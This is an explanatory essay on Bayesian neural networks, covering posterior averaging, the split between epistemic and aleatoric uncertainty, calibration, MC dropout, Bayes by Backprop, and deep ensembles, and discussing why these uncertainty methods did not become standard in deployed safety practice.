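# Why Bayesian Neural Networks Never Became Standard in Deployed Safety Practice

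## What a Bayesian neural network is and what uncertainty was meant to do for safety

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, where an ordinary network has one fixed value for each. Training produces a distribution over all the weight settings compatible with the data, and a prediction is an average over that distribution. If those settings give different answers for some input, the training data does not determine the right answer. Researchers at Bell Laboratories proposed the first versions in the late 1980s.

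After 2015 many researchers promoted such networks, and approximations to them that need less computation, as a way to make AI safer to deploy. The software in a car, or a program that reads medical scans, could flag cases it had not learned to handle so that a person could take over. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the usual argument that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer gives false assurance, whereas high reported uncertainty lets a human step in before anyone acts on the answer. But the methods did not become standard. In November 2024 some of the field's leading researchers met to discuss why at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. In the meeting's report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues concede that Bayesian methods for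 deep learning often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact".

Here, "deployed safety practice" means the methods that operators rely on to prevent harm from cars, medical devices and frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots). A method qualifies if the operator would have to reconsider whether the system was safe to run once the method was removed. Hundreds of papers or a successful prototype are not enough.

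### One setting of the weights

A neural network is a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input, such as the pixels of a camera image, and $w$ is the list of all the weights. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by some of the weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. In a classifier, a final step called the softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1, such as 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "no pedestrian".

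Training requires a dataset $D$ of inputs with their correct labels, and a loss $L(w)$, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct labels when its weights are $w$. An optimiser starts from random weights and takes many small steps downhill,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It ends near a minimum, $\hat{w} = \arg\min_w L(w)$. This single setting is a point estimate. As Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe it, the procedure discards all other possible settings.

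Using only one setting is a problem because the data usually do not single one out. A large network has so many weights that very different settings fit the training data about equally well, and those settings can disagree about new inputs. The softmax probability comes from one setting, so it does not reveal the disagreement. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016), a doctoral thesis, sketches a two-class problem in which the learned score keeps rising beyond the range of the training examples, giving a point far outside that range probability 1 for one class. Other functions that fit the same examples would have put the point in the other class, so the probability of 1 reflects an arbitrary choice among them.

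### An average over all settings

The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weight settings assumed before anyone looks at the data. A common choice is an independent Gaussian around zero for every weight (whether that is a sensible choice is a long story of its own). The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed labels if the weights were $w$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have been taken into account:

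$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

Settings that made the observed labels probable gain weight, and the others lose it. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

This is the Bayesian model average. Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave pedestrian probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65, whereas the most probable setting alone would have given 0.9.

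Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for a real network, because it requires the normalising integral $p(D)$, also called the evidence, which runs over every possible combination of weights. This integral has an exact solution for linear regression with Gaussian distributions, but not for a neural network, which is nonlinear in its weights. Evaluating it on a grid is also infeasible. With ten values per weight, a grid requires 100 evaluations for two weights and $10^{100}$ for a hundred weights, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and large language models have billions of weights. Drawing random weights from the prior is little better, since almost every draw fits the data terribly and contributes almost nothing to the integral. The regions that do matter are small and scattered. Jospin and colleagues describe the posterior of a neural network as high-dimensional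 and highly nonconvex, meaning roughly that it has many separate peaks.

Even if $p(D)$ were known, the model average would still be hard to compute, because it is another integral of the same size. In practice, one draws a few dozen weight settings from an approximate posterior, runs the network once with each, and averages the outputs. Every Bayesian neural network of useful size therefore relies on an approximation, and the quality of its warnings depends on how good that approximation is.

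### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, the uncertainty about rain is aleatoric. If the forecaster estimates the chance at 20% from so little data that the estimate is unreliable, the uncertainty about the estimate is epistemic.

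The difference matters to a safety engineer because the remedies differ. If a wet lens blurs a shape at the roadside, more training images taken through wet lenses will not make the shape readable, but a better sensor or slower driving might. If the shape is a person on a kind of vehicle that never appeared in the training images, the remedy is to collect such images and to be careful in the meantime.

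The usual way to separate the two uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of yes, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, take the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty and the average of the individual entropies as the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part. Mathematically it is the mutual information between the label and the weights: the amount that one would expect to learn about the weights by finding out the true label.

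Suppose four networks, each with weights drawn from the posterior, estimate the probability that the same camera image contains a pedestrian. In the first case, all four give 0.5. In the second, two give 0.99 and two give 0.01.

| Pedestrian probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy of the four | Difference (disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
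| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The two cases have the same average and the same total entropy. But in the first, the networks agree that the image is ambiguous, while in the second, each is nearly certain and they contradict one another, so about 0.92 of the 1 bit comes from disagreement. An ordinary network corresponds to one of the four. On the second image it would output 0.99 or 0.01, depending on chance differences in training, and nothing in its output would indicate a problem. The clearest case for the Bayesian approach is that comparing several networks reveals this disagreement.

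The split itself is disputed, however. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty (the part that more training data would remove) can contradict the usual entropy measure of it (the last column of the table). The proof uses an example with two kinds of input. All the training data are of the first kind, whose labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, unrelated to those flips, determines the label of every input of the second kind. An ideal Bayesian predictor therefore has one bit of uncertainty about an input of the second kind. The entropy measure counts all of it as epistemic, but more training data of the first kind would not reduce it. A single example of the second kind would remove it.

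Young accepts that the definition is consistent if "more data" can come from anywhere, but notes that people who use it in practice mean more of the same data. A carmaker that collects only daytime images has much the same problem with night driving. The arithmetic in the table still holds, but driving more of the same roads will not necessarily shrink the last column.

### Calibration, shift and abstention

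Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is of little use if the probabilities are wrong. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. If a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, it is overconfident, with a gap of |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2.

To get one figure for a whole test set, researchers sort the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use this expected calibration error as their main summary:

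$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the fraction correct in a bin and conf is the mean confidence. If the 100 predictions above were the whole test set, the error would be 0.2. Add 900 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 540 are correct, and it drops to 0.02, although the classifier is as overconfident at 90% as before. For this reason *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, suggests the maximum gap over all bins for applications that cannot tolerate large hidden errors.

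A well-calibrated program can still be useless. If half of all images contain a pedestrian, a program that outputs a probability of 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which images contain one.

Another limitation is that engineers measure calibration on held-out data that resemble the training data. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as a new brand of scanner in a hospital or the first snow of the winter. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data. Gal gives the example of a website that identifies dog breeds, to which someone uploads a photograph of a cat. No breed is correct, so if the site must return one, it should also signal that the image is unlike anything in its training data. Calibration measured on dogs does not show how reliable the site's confidence will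 be on cats. Researchers hoped that a Bayesian network would do better, because weight settings that produce similar predictions for dogs might produce different ones for the cat.

The simplest way to use that signal is for the system to abstain from acting on its own prediction when its confidence falls below a threshold. Gal proposes passing such inputs to a human, or to a slower and more elaborate model. The right threshold depends on the losses from wrong actions and handovers. Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 100 and a handover has a loss of 1. Acting with probability $p$ of being right has an expected loss of $100(1-p)$, which is below 1 only when $p$ exceeds 0.99, so the system should act above 0.99 and hand over otherwise. Now suppose the system is overconfident, and predictions with a stated confidence of 0.995 are right only 90% of the time. The rule is still correct, but because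 the stated confidence is wrong, the system acts on all of these predictions, with an expected loss of 10 each instead of the 1 from handing over.

Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee good probability estimates. At the Dagstuhl meeting, the researcher Alexander Alemi pointed out that Bayesian predictions are provably optimal only in expectation, and only if the assumed model is correct.

### The work of the 1990s

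David MacKay first made Bayesian training a working method in 1992. Earlier papers from Bell Laboratories had put a prior on the weights and written down Bayes' rule for them, and in 1991 John Denker and Yann LeCun had suggested computing the result with the Laplace approximation. This method trains the network as usual to find a peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the posterior curves there in every direction, and puts a Gaussian of matching width on the peak. The sharper the curvature in a direction, the more tightly the data constrain the weights in that direction. Integrals over a Gaussian are easy, so the method also yields an estimate of the evidence $p(D)$. MacKay showed that this estimate tended to be higher for networks that did better on new data, so it could help choose the size of a network without a separate test set. However, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood,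 and Generalization* (2022) explains that the Gaussian covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. The method also requires inverting a matrix of curvatures with one row and one column for every weight. MacKay's networks were small and shallow, but for a network with a million weights this matrix has a trillion entries.

Radford Neal, at the University of Toronto, dropped the Gaussian assumption in a 1995 thesis and sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a technique from physics. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable settings are lower. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for many small steps, and accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, P_{\text{end}}/P_{\text{start}})$, where $P$ is the joint probability of position and momentum. The unknown $p(D)$ cancels in that ratio. If the algorithm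 runs for long enough, the accepted points are draws from the exact posterior. The drawback is that each small step, in the standard version, uses the entire training set. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, still recommends the method for problems of "moderate scale". On a larger problem, Neal reports that a network with 239,370 parameters, trained on 45,000 tiny images, took 11 days on a modern graphics card and some 100,000 passes through the data, compared with perhaps a few hundred passes for ordinary training. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) describes the years up to 2011 as "more than a decade of no further work". This slightly overstates the gap, since Neal was still publishing on the subject in 2006, but few others were. Meanwhile, ordinary training kept scaling to larger networks. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues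 (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, date the modern era to 2012, when a network trained on graphics processors far outdid earlier systems at recognising objects in photographs. It had about 60 million weights, and neither MacKay's method nor Neal's could be run at that size.

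## 2015–2017: Variational training, dropout sampling and deep ensembles

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at DeepMind and the University of Cambridge published three ways of estimating a network's uncertainty that needed little beyond the ordinary tools of deep learning. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight by gradient descent. MC dropout reuses dropout, a training technique that many networks already included. A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times. These methods could run on networks far too large for MacKay's or Neal's methods, but they approximated the posterior much more crudely.

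### A mean and a width for every weight

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of some simple family of distributions. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp suggested it for neural networks in 1993, and Alex Graves revived it in 2011. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues fitted it into the standard training procedure. They named their algorithm Bayes by Backprop, after backpropagation, the usual way of computing a network's gradients.

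Every weight gets its own independent Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\theta$ be the full list of means and standard deviations, and $q(w \mid \theta)$ the distribution over weights that they define. Training looks for the $\theta$ that brings $q$ closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over draws from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions match, and large when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has almost none. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

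$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\bigr) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \log p(D).$$

The last term contains the integral that nobody can compute, but it does not depend on $\theta$, so training can leave it out. The other two terms are the training objective. The expected log-likelihood rewards weights that fit the data, and the divergence term penalises distributions that differ from the prior. Without that penalty, every $\sigma$ would shrink towards zero and training would return a point estimate. If there were no data, training would make $q$ equal to the prior.

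To minimise this objective, one needs its gradient with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the difficulty is that the weights are random draws. The solution is to separate the randomness from the parameters by writing each weight as

$$w = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

If $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the draw is $\varepsilon = 1.2$, then $w = 0.62$. Raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $w$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 raises $w$ by 0.012, so if a larger $w$ fits the data better, the step increases both. If the draw were $-1.2$ and a larger $w$ still fit better, the step would increase $\mu$ and reduce $\sigma$. Over many draws, these changes average out to the true gradient, which Graves's earlier version only approximated.

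In each training step, the program draws an $\varepsilon$ for every weight, computes the weights, runs a batch of examples through the network and backpropagates as usual to get the gradient for each $w$. It uses that gradient to update $\mu$, and the gradient multiplied by $\varepsilon$ to update $\sigma$, with small corrections for the prior and for $q$ itself. In practice, it adjusts $\rho$ rather than $\sigma$ directly, where $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, to keep $\sigma$ positive. Deep learning libraries already had code for nearly all of this.

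The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one, and Blundell and colleagues found that each training step took about twice as long as a step with dropout. But one can draw any number of different networks from $q$.

Their main test was MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with two hidden layers of various sizes and measured the percentage of test digits that each network misclassified:

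| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With the plain Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop did no better than ordinary training at the smallest size and worse at the other two. It matched dropout only with a prior that mixed two Gaussians around zero, one wide and one very narrow, so that most weights would be close to zero and a few could be large. This prior became part of the method, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still describes Bayes by Backprop with such a mixture, using default widths of 0.1 and 1.5.

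The evidence on uncertainty was thinner than the MNIST evidence on accuracy. On a toy curve-fitting problem, the spread of predictions widened where there were no data, whereas an ordinary network confidently picked one curve. In a more interesting test, a program decided whether to eat each of a series of mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5 points. Eating a poisonous one lost 35 points half of the time and earned 5 otherwise, an average loss of 15. Refusing earned nothing. For each mushroom, the Bayesian program drew two sets of weights from $q$, averaged their predicted rewards and took the action with the higher average. This is a variant of Thompson sampling, which in its basic form draws one set and acts as if it were correct. While the weights are uncertain, different draws lead to different choices, so the program explores. It soon chose almost perfectly. A program that always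 took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 mushrooms.

Blundell and colleagues also used the widths to prune a trained network, ranking its weights by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and setting the lowest-ranked ones to zero. Removing 95% of the 2.4 million weights raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.29%, so the finished network could take far less storage than the doubled parameter count suggests.

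### Dropout left on at test time

By 2015, dropout was very widely used to reduce overfitting, which is when a network fits chance details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. During training, the program sets each unit's output to zero with some fixed probability, often one half in large networks, and draws a new random pattern for every example. This prevents the units from becoming too dependent on one another. After training, practitioners usually switch dropout off and scale the weights to compensate.

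Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Their argument begins by treating dropout as a distribution over weights. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all of its outgoing weights to zero, so if $M$ is the matrix of trained weights for a layer, each random pattern produces a matrix

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p),$$

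where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. These random matrices define a distribution $q$, and $M$ contains the parameters that training can adjust. One can then put this $q$ into the same kind of objective as before, with a data term and a divergence from the prior.

If one estimates the data term with a single random draw per training example, the result is the loss that dropout training already minimises. The divergence from the prior reduces, approximately, to a constant plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. That is the standard penalty known as weight decay, which most people were adding anyway to keep weights small. The two objectives coincide when the strength $\lambda$ of the weight decay satisfies

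$$\lambda = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\tau},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\tau$ is the assumed precision of the labels (one divided by the variance of their noise) and $l$ is a length-scale that expresses how quickly the function is expected to vary. On this argument, anyone who had trained a network with dropout and weight decay had been doing variational inference without knowing it. Strictly, the model whose posterior they approximate is a deep Gaussian process, a layered distribution over functions that behaves like a very wide Bayesian network.

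The full derivation is in a separate appendix with the same main title, by Gal and Ghahramani (2015). Dropout gives each weight exactly two possible values, its trained value and zero. To compare this with a smooth prior, the derivation replaces each value with a very narrow Gaussian, but the divergence from the prior goes to infinity as the width goes to zero. The derivation avoids this by fixing the width at a value so small, such as $10^{-33}$, that it is effectively zero on a computer. The term that would have diverged is then a large constant, which does not affect where the optimum lies. This is enough to show that the two training procedures find the same $M$. It is weaker support for the idea that $q$ resembles the posterior, because the divergence between them, which the method minimises, is infinite in the limit.

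To make a prediction for an input $x$, one runs the network $T$ times with dropout on and collects the outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$. For a single numerical output, the predictive mean and variance are

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \bar{y}^{\,2}.$$

The term $\tau^{-1}$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and the remaining terms give the variance of the predictions across passes. If four passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2, their mean is 2.1 and their variance is 4.46 − 4.41 = 0.05. With $\tau = 10$, the total variance is 0.15, which is a standard deviation of about 0.39. For a classifier, one averages the class probabilities over the passes.

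Gal and Ghahramani first tried this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, testing how networks extrapolated far beyond the data. An ordinary dropout network predicted a plainly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the same network was still wrong, but the standard deviation of its predictions grew away from the data. With tanh units, however, whose output levels off for large inputs, the uncertainty stopped growing with distance. The plots used 1,000 passes through the network, though ten were enough for a reasonable estimate.

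In a second demonstration, they ran 12 progressively rotated images of the digit 1 through an MNIST classifier 100 times each. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 to 7 as the rotation increased. For the images in the middle, the output for class 5 varied between passes across almost the entire range from 0 to 1.

They also compared the method with Graves's 2011 variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, a 2015 method that passes means and variances through the network. The tests used ten small regression datasets and networks with one hidden layer, of 50 units in most cases. MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten. Log-likelihood measures the probability that a method assigned to the true answers, so it penalises both wrong predictions and misplaced confidence. MC dropout's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, was the lowest or tied for lowest on nine.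 Some margins were small. On the Boston housing data the error was 2.97 ± 0.19, against 3.01 ± 0.18 for probabilistic backpropagation and 4.32 ± 0.29 for Graves's method. On the larger protein dataset the gap was clear, at 4.36 against 4.73 and 4.84. The comparison did not include Bayes by Backprop, which Gal and Ghahramani dismissed as too computationally demanding, on the grounds that it doubles the number of parameters, takes longer to converge and is no more accurate.

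Dropout sampling was appealing partly because it was fast. On one dataset of 11,934 records, training took 95 seconds, or 276 including an automatic search for $\tau$, compared with 220 for probabilistic backpropagation. In a simulation, an agent collecting rewards used one random dropout pass per decision as a form of Thompson sampling. It reached a given level of reward in 25 batches, compared with 175 for the usual strategy of occasional random moves, but it later stopped improving because it kept exploring.

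MC dropout spread mainly because it was easy to adopt. Gal and Ghahramani stressed that it worked "without changing either the models or the optimisation". Someone with a trained dropout network did not have to retrain it, choose a new prior or store more weights. They only had to leave dropout on, run the network several times in a short loop and average the results. The passes are independent, so with enough parallel hardware they take no longer than one. Bayes by Backprop, by contrast, required rewriting every layer and tuning a mixture prior before seeing any benefit. Researchers who soon proposed a competing method also attributed MC dropout's popularity to its simple implementation.

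### Training the same network five times

That competing method also came from DeepMind, and one of its inventors, Charles Blundell, had been first author on the Bayes by Backprop paper. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) thought that dropout looked more like an average over many networks than like a posterior. They argued that a posterior has to depend on the data, whereas practitioners ordinarily don't tune the dropout rate to the data. If averaging was the useful part, one could average separately trained networks instead.

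The recipe for deep ensembles starts with a proper scoring rule as the training loss. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. One example is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 has an expected score of $0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 = -0.61$, which is better than −0.76 for stating 0.9 or −0.69 for stating 0.5. Simple accuracy is not proper, since forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 would both count as "yes" and score the same. The usual loss for classifiers is already the negative of this logarithmic score, so it doesn't need to change.

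Regression does need a change. Networks that predict numbers usually minimise the squared error, which includes no estimate of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the network two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and minimised

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A small variance shrinks the first term but magnifies any error in the second, so the network does best by predicting a variance that matches its typical error for such inputs.

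One then trains $M$ copies, with five as the recommended default. Each starts from different random weights and sees the whole dataset in a different random order. Older ensemble methods had given each member a random resample of the data, but such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and here it made the results worse. The recipe also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. For regression, the combined mean is $\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m$ and the combined variance is

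$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\right).$$

The first part is the average noise that the members predict, and the part in brackets is their disagreement. These correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The ensemble had a better log-likelihood than MC dropout on eight of the same ten regression datasets, but a higher typical error on eight. The table below covers five of the datasets and uses negative log-likelihood (NLL), so that lower is better in every column. The "longer training" column shows results that Gal and Ghahramani added in October 2016, after training the same dropout networks for ten times as many passes through the data.

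| Dataset | Error, MC dropout | Error, ensemble | NLL, MC dropout | NLL, MC dropout with longer training | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.39 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 2.94 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.18 |

This result is closer to a draw than the later reputation of ensembles suggests. With longer training, MC dropout has the better log-likelihood on two of the five datasets, Boston housing and concrete, though it used far more training than the ensemble. The ensemble also had an advantage unrelated to having five members, because its networks predicted a separate noise level for each input while MC dropout used one value of $\tau$ for a whole dataset.

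A mistake in MC dropout's error bars also made the ensemble look better. In October 2016 Gal and Ghahramani announced that their earlier standard errors had been 4.5 times too large, so the Boston figure should have been ±0.19, not ±0.85. The table in the ensembles paper still has the old error bars. With those, the two methods' error bars overlap on the concrete and energy datasets, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues marked the methods as equally good. With the corrected error bars there is no overlap, and MC dropout is more accurate on both datasets.

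The image experiments favoured ensembles much more clearly. On MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ensembles beat MC dropout with the same number of passes on accuracy and on both measures of probability quality. The MNIST networks were then shown images of letters, for which no digit is correct. As members were added, the ensemble's predictions spread over the ten digits much faster than those of MC dropout, which remained nearly certain about some letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. On a mix of digits and letters, MC dropout had low accuracy even among predictions above a high confidence threshold, because these included confident answers about letters. The ensemble did much better.

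Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested deep ensembles on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories of photographs, and believed they were the first to evaluate predictive uncertainty on it. A single network had an error of 22.2% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.959. An ensemble of five had 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten had 18.7% and 0.789, so most of the gain came from the first five networks. They did not run MC dropout on ImageNet because of the computation required, so the direct evidence against MC dropout came from small images.

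Ensembles were also practical because they only required repeating a network's usual training, for example five times. MC dropout, by contrast, needs a network trained with dropout, which some of the best image classifiers of the time, such as residual networks, did not use.

### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian and expected its success to surprise researchers in Bayesian deep learning. They argued that a Bayesian model average assumes one setting of the weights is correct, and spreads probability across many settings because the correct one is not yet known. An ensemble combines several models into a more powerful one, which can help even when none of them is correct.

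In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) rejected that division. Wilson argued that the defining feature of a Bayesian method is averaging over weight settings instead of using only one, and that the prior and Bayes' rule are secondary. Ordinary training approximates the posterior with a single point. An ensemble uses several points, each at a good solution, and so better approximates the integral in the Bayesian model average. Wilson also answered the argument about combining models. Members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and fit the same data, so when more data leaves only one plausible solution, the members converge on it, as a posterior would.

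On this view, deep ensembles have an advantage over Bayes by Backprop because they cover several peaks of the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg summarise experiments by Stanislav Fort and colleagues in which networks with different random starts ended up in separate regions of low loss, with barriers of high loss between them. A Gaussian around one solution covers a single region, where most weight settings give similar predictions, so a second draw from that region adds little information. A solution from another region may give very different predictions.

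In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) tested this on a one-dimensional problem small enough for 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to give a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference with independent Gaussians, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer still, but drawing more samples barely changed the variational result. They argue that the goal is an accurate average prediction, which does not require an accurate approximation of the posterior.

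The opposing view is that a Bayesian approximation should at least approach the posterior with more computation. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) points out that plain ensembles are not guaranteed to do so. Their members are weighted equally, and nothing ensures that the chance of a member landing in a region matches that region's posterior probability. Several members may also learn the same function, in which case adding members changes little. In the paper's one-dimensional test, plain ensembles were overconfident between clusters of data compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whereas Wilson and Izmailov had found them good there. These opposite results on two toy problems suggest that the quality of the approximation varies from case to case, as one would expect without a guarantee.

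D'Angelo and Fortuin repaired the method by making the members push each other apart. Each member $w_i$ moves according to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\left(\nabla_{w_i} \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right),$$

where $k$ is a similarity that is largest when two members are close. The first term is ordinary training and the second is the repulsion. They proved that the members' distribution converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity. Tim Pearce and colleagues had earlier proposed a different repair, in which each member's penalty pulls it towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

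Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, take a position in between. They show that the ensemble formulas follow from approximate Bayesian inference if the prior is a Gaussian that matches the weight decay and the posterior is replaced by equal spikes of zero width at the trained solutions. They call this a "crude approximation" because the real peaks have some width, and ignoring it understates the epistemic uncertainty. Putting a small Gaussian around each solution adds the missing uncertainty. They do this after training, and only for the last layer.

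In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) proved that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if the prior can be learned from the data, a practice known as empirical Bayes. When a prior puts all of its probability on parameter settings that fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule multiplies each of them by the same likelihood, so the posterior is identical to the prior. If every member of an ensemble has reached the best possible fit, the ensemble is therefore the exact posterior for a prior that puts all of its probability on those same members.

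The theorem is correct but proves less than its title suggests. By the same reasoning, a single network that fits the data as well as possible is also exactly Bayesian, with a prior that puts all its probability on that network. Because this definition of Bayesian also covers the overconfident single network, it cannot explain why ensembles give better warnings. Statisticians also disagree about whether to fit the prior to the data, as Blundell and colleagues noted in 2015 when they tried a version of this and got worse results.

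Other researchers explain ensembles without a posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) relates them to the bootstrap, which refits a model to resampled data to see how much the fit varies. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, gives a simpler reason. For the usual losses, the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the members. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their logarithmic losses average 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. This holds whether or not the networks are related to a posterior. The same study concludes that ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense, but that variants with convergence guarantees have not outperformed plain ensembles.

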